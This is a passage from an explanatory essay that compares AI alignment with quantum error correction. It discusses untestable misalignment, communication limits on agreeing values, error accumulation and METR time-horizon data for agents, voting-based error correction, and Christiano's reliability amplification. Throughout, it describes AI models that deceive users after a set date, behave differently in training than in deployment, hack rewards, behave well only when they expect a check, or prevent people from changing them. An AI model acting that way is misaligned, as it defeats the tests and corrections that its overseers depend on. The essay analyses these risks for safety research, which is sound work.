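For example, a model's goal may be to help its users, or to help them until the end of 2030 and then deceive them. Every test before 2031 gives the same result in both cases. Arvan concludes that nobody can tell whether a model has learned a misaligned version of its goals until it misbehaves, and that safety testing can at best create an illusion of success.

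The logic is sound, but it applies to everything people learn from experience. The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated this with the made-up colour "grue", which describes things that are green if first observed before a certain future date and blue otherwise. All the emeralds seen so far fit both "green" and "grue". Similarly, Google's measurements fit both the hypothesis that its quantum chip will stay below the threshold and the hypothesis that it will do so only until 2030. Engineers have no proof that the second hypothesis is false, but they have good reason to ignore it, as they do, because nothing in the chip could cause the change.

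Arvan's argument therefore rules out certainty, which no engineer has about any machine. It doesn't show that evidence is worthless, since passing a test that a misaligned model would probably fail is still evidence of alignment. It also doesn't show that aligned models cannot exist.

A change of behaviour is more plausible in an AI than in a chip, however. Melo and colleagues mention the theoretical possibility that a large model pursues the intended goal during training and switches to another when people start using it. A model that could distinguish training from use might have a reason to behave differently in each. This makes Arvan's worry more serious, but his proof cannot establish whether models do this, which has to be tested by experiment.

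### The cost of agreeing on values

The computer scientist Aran Nayebi has tried to calculate how much communication alignment requires. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) introduced the approach, and *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) gives the later results.

In his model, N agents, some human and some AI, exchange messages about M objectives. An objective gives every possible situation a score between 0 and 1. The agents start with different beliefs and information. They reach agreement when, for each objective, any two of them expect the same score to within ε, with probability greater than 1 − δ. Nayebi proved that in the worst case they must exchange at least about

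M × N² × log(1/ε)

bits, apart from a constant factor. This limit holds for every way of exchanging messages, even among perfectly rational agents with unlimited computing power. In that respect it is much stronger than the 1994 argument against quantum computers, which covered only the methods people had thought of.

But the limit is often very low. With ten objectives, five agents and ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 1,700 bits, the size of about 200 characters of plain text. The limit becomes prohibitive only when the number of objectives is enormous. For example, a separate objective for every combination of 100 yes-or-no facts about the world would make about 10³⁰ objectives, too many for any conversation to cover. Nayebi concludes that nobody can hope to encode "all human values" and that developers should agree on a short list.

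The difficulties are greater for agents with limited computing power, who have to learn about one another by sampling. If two agents disagree about only a billionth of all situations, they need on the order of a billion random samples to find the disagreement. Nayebi infers from results like this that reward hacking, in which an AI scores well on the stated objective but violates the intention behind it, is inevitable somewhere in a large enough space of situations. He recommends concentrating on the situations that matter most for safety. This avoids the worst of the problem because a tester who knows which rare situation to worry about can create it instead of waiting for it to turn up at random.

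His most dramatic figure is an upper limit on the number of steps that one particular procedure might need. For two agents with one objective and very loose standards of agreement, he calculates that this limit far exceeds the number of atoms in the universe. A better procedure could need far fewer steps.

Nayebi writes that alignment is "tractable in principle", provided that developers limit the objectives and use the structure of the task. He also says he has found a suitable small set of objectives for corrigibility, which means that an AI lets people correct it or shut it down. However, he treats alignment as agreement in his theorems. He assumes that the agents report their expectations honestly, and the theorems do not guarantee that an AI will act on what it has agreed to.

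### Errors that multiply

The closest match to the early case against quantum computers is an argument about reliability. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has argued that errors must accumulate in language models, because they write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each step has a probability ε of going wrong, the chance that n steps all go right is

(1 − ε)ⁿ

The same formula applies to a quantum computer without error correction. With an error rate of 0.1 per cent per step, a model completes 1,000 steps without an error about 37 per cent of the time and almost never completes 10,000.

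The formula assumes that steps fail independently and at the same rate, and that no later step can repair an earlier mistake. The last assumption is often false. Programmers fix most of their mistakes, and an AI that runs its own program and reads the error messages can do the same. Finding out how fast success actually declines therefore requires measurement.

METR, a research organisation, measures it using tasks that take people from seconds to hours. It tests AI agents, models that carry out a series of actions on their own, and reports a "time horizon", the length of task that an agent completes with a given probability. In early 2025 the best agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50 per cent horizon of 59 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of only 15 minutes. According to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), horizons at both levels were doubling about every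 seven months, and later models have much longer ones.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) found that a simple rule fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve. Under this rule, an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate then falls exponentially as tasks get longer, like radioactivity over time, and its 50 per cent horizon is its half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The rule predicts an 80 per cent horizon of 19 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, not far from the measured 15.

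Ord took this as indirect evidence that agents were bad at recovering from their mistakes. People seemed to be better at it. In METR's data, people completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half and more than 20 per cent of those that took 12 hours. A constant failure rate would imply about 6 per cent for the 12-hour tasks.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a larger experiment with tasks of adjustable length, analysed 10,664 runs by nine models and also found exponential decline in most cases. A constant failure rate per step was the best fit for 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. In the others, strong models were almost perfect up to a certain length and then failed abruptly.

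Ord has since changed his mind about METR's data. Hamilton (2026) fitted a curve in which the failure rate can rise or fall during a task:

success rate = exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ)

Here t is the length of the task, λ sets the time scale, and k sets the shape. If k = 1, the failure rate is constant. If k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted Hamilton's finding that k was below 1 for every model, typically about 0.6, compared with 0.37 for people. The table shows what these values imply if all three curves have a 50 per cent horizon of one hour.

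| Length of task | Constant failure rate (k = 1) | Typical AI agent (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99% | 94% | 86% |
| 15 minutes | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 16 hours | 0.002% | 3% | 14% |

So LeCun's formula may underestimate success on long tasks and overestimate it on short ones. The estimates differ most when a user needs high reliability. With a constant failure rate, this agent would succeed 99 per cent of the time on tasks of up to 52 seconds, but with k = 0.6 the limit is about 3 seconds. Another curve that fits the data slightly better gives a limit 20 times longer than that, and Ord concludes that nobody knows the true figure.

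*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that we cannot tell from such curves whether agents become more reliable during a task. Suppose an agent fails at a constant rate on every task, with a half-life of one hour on hard tasks and four hours on easy ones, and the tests contain equal numbers of both. It completes 28 per cent of the four-hour tasks and 13 per cent of the eight-hour tasks. A single constant failure rate that gave 28 per cent at four hours would give 8 per cent at eight, so the agent's failure rate seems to fall during a task, but only because most of the long tasks it completes are easy ones.

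Running the same task several times helps to separate the two explanations. Zhao's analysis of repeated runs does not support a falling failure rate. For five leading models in METR's older data, it suggests that the rate rises during a task, although this depends on assumptions that cannot be tested with those data. In the newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. Zhao adds that the apparent rise might only mean that human working time is a poor measure of difficulty.

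### A million steps without an error

If each step is simple enough to check, error correction works for AI much as it does for other computers. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Leading models of the time, working alone, had done well with five or six disks and failed almost completely with more.

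The researchers used a separate language model call for each move and included only the information that move required. They repeated each call until one answer led every other by k votes. They also discarded answers with signs of trouble, such as incorrect formatting, because a model that gets the format wrong may have reasoned badly too. The system used fairly small models and completed the puzzle without error.

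If a model gives the right answer with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer wins the vote with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.99, a lead of three votes gives about a 34 per cent chance of completing all the moves correctly, and a lead of four gives 99 per cent. With p = 0.9, a lead of eight gives 98 per cent. Longer tasks need little extra redundancy per step, as in the threshold theorem. For p = 0.99, a puzzle with a million times as many moves needs a lead of seven votes instead of four.

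This method also has a threshold. In this two-answer case, voting makes errors more likely if p is below one half. If a model is right 40 per cent of the time, voting until one answer leads by four selects the right answer only about 16 per cent of the time. The calculation also assumes that repeated answers are independent and that someone has already divided the task into small steps.

Meyerson and colleagues cite quantum computing as a field in which error correction makes large systems possible. Their comparison, LeCun's argument and METR's measurements all concern reliability, not an AI's goals. An agent could carry out a million steps without a mistake towards something nobody wanted, and greater reliability would then make it more dangerous.

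### Comparing alignment with the quantum problem

Quantum error correction depends on several features that the Hanoi experiment largely shares. Alignment has some of them only in part and may lack others.

| Feature | Quantum error correction | Towers of Hanoi | An AI's goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact specification of a correct state | The code supplies it | The rules supply it | Nobody has a complete one |
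| Measured error rate | Yes | Yes | Only for faults that testers recognise |
| Errors indifferent to detection | Yes | No sign otherwise | Not guaranteed |
| A check that does not need the answer | Syndrome measurement | Comparing answers | For some tasks only |
| Independent checkers | Roughly | Roughly | Doubtful for copies of one model |
| Freedom to fail and retry | Yes | Yes | Perhaps not with very capable systems |

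Nobody can define good behaviour as exactly as the five-qubit code defines its valid states. The code uses four checks, and any state that fails one of them contains an error. Melo and colleagues need a judge that can recognise good behaviour, and Nayebi's results suggest that a complete list of human values would be too long to communicate. Rules for a narrow purpose are easier to specify. For example, a company can forbid an AI to delete files outside a certain folder, and a program can enforce that rule.

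An experimenter can measure how often a quantum gate fails and compare the result with the threshold. Developers can also count how often a model breaks a rule in tests, but the count includes only violations that the testers notice, in situations they thought of. Even if a model passes 10,000 random tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.03 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence), which would mean 300,000 failures in a billion uses. Developers also have no known threshold to compare the rate with, because nobody has shown that a misalignment rate below some value can be reduced indefinitely.

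A stray particle disturbs a qubit in the same way whether or not anyone is about to measure the syndrome, but an AI with the wrong goals might behave well when it expects a check. Its failures could then be rarest in the tests meant to find them. Error correction can still handle some deliberate errors. The seven-qubit code corrects any error on one qubit, even one chosen by an adversary, but an adversary who can reach two qubits can defeat it. The corresponding protection for AI would be a guarantee that only a few components can go wrong at once, which is hard to give if the same model does all the work.

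An operator can read a syndrome without knowing the answer the computer is working towards. Some of an AI's work can also be checked without knowing the answer. For example, tests can show that a program works even if the tester could not have written it, and voting in the Hanoi experiment needs no answer key. But agreement between votes shows only that a model is consistent. A model that always pursues the same wrong goal would pass, much as a logical error passes every check in a quantum code.

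Adding checkers helps most when their errors are independent. If three checkers each miss 10 per cent of faults independently, all three miss one fault in 1,000. But if 5 per cent of faults are of a kind that no checker can recognise, adding checkers never reduces the share of missed faults below 5 per cent. Copies of one model have the same training and probably many of the same blind spots. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's analysis of METR's data, which found that an agent's repeated attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed in 83 per cent of cases, compared with about 60 per cent expected if the attempts were independent. Some tasks are beyond a given model, and asking it again doesn't help. These figures are about ability, but a flaw in a model's goals would be at least as likely to appear in every copy.

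Experimenters could fail at quantum error correction for more than 20 years and keep trying. Fault-tolerant circuits also rely on retrying when an ancilla fails its test. Developers can usually retrain one of today's AI models if it behaves badly, but they might not get a second attempt with a system capable of preventing people from changing it. Corrigibility is valuable because it would preserve the freedom to retry, although developers would need to get corrigibility itself right in time.

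### Christiano's attempt to use redundancy

In 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed applying redundancy, as used in computing, to alignment, a method he called reliability amplification. It was part of a larger plan to build a powerful AI by combining many weaker ones that people could trust. The risk of failure grows with the number of agents in such a combination, as it does with the number of steps in a long computation. If the combination relies on ten agents and each has a 1 per cent chance of behaving badly, the whole has about a 10 per cent chance of doing so.

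His remedy resembles von Neumann's majority vote. Three agents discuss a decision, each proposes an action, and they vote for the proposals they approve of. The system then picks at random from the most popular. Suppose each agent is independently malicious with probability ε. If ε = 0.01, exactly one agent is malicious about 3 per cent of the time, and two or more are malicious about 0.03 per cent of the time (roughly 3ε²). If the two good agents always recognise each other's proposals as good, they outvote a single malicious agent, and the failure rate falls from 1 per cent to about 0.03 per cent. If they cannot recognise good proposals at all, the choice among the three is random and the failure rate stays at about 1 per cent.

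Christiano explained why this is harder than voting on a bit:

- A calculation has one right answer, but a decision may have many good ones. If there are 99 good options and one bad one, and agents who choose different good options cannot recognise each other's as good, nothing distinguishes the bad option from the rest.
- Decisions come in sequences. An agent may choose an action as part of a plan that the others do not understand, so they cannot take over if it fails later. The agents therefore have to agree on a shared plan as well as on the next action.
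- The agents need roughly equal abilities. A malicious agent much cleverer than the others could steer them towards a proposal with a flaw they cannot see.
- Discussion takes up time that the agents could have spent on the problem, so the group may be more reliable but less capable.

The equal-abilities condition has no counterpart in a quantum code. A faulty qubit cannot persuade its neighbours that it is correct.

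Another objection is that agents may not fail at random. If certain questions cause nearly every agent to fail, the bad agents will be in the majority on those questions, and voting will make failure more likely. Christiano treated this as a separate problem, which he called security amplification. *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* criticizes the larger plan more generally, on the grounds that no single concrete design seems to satisfy all its requirements at once. Christiano himself had described reliability amplification as a hope and said he was not sure what else to try if some version of voting did not work.
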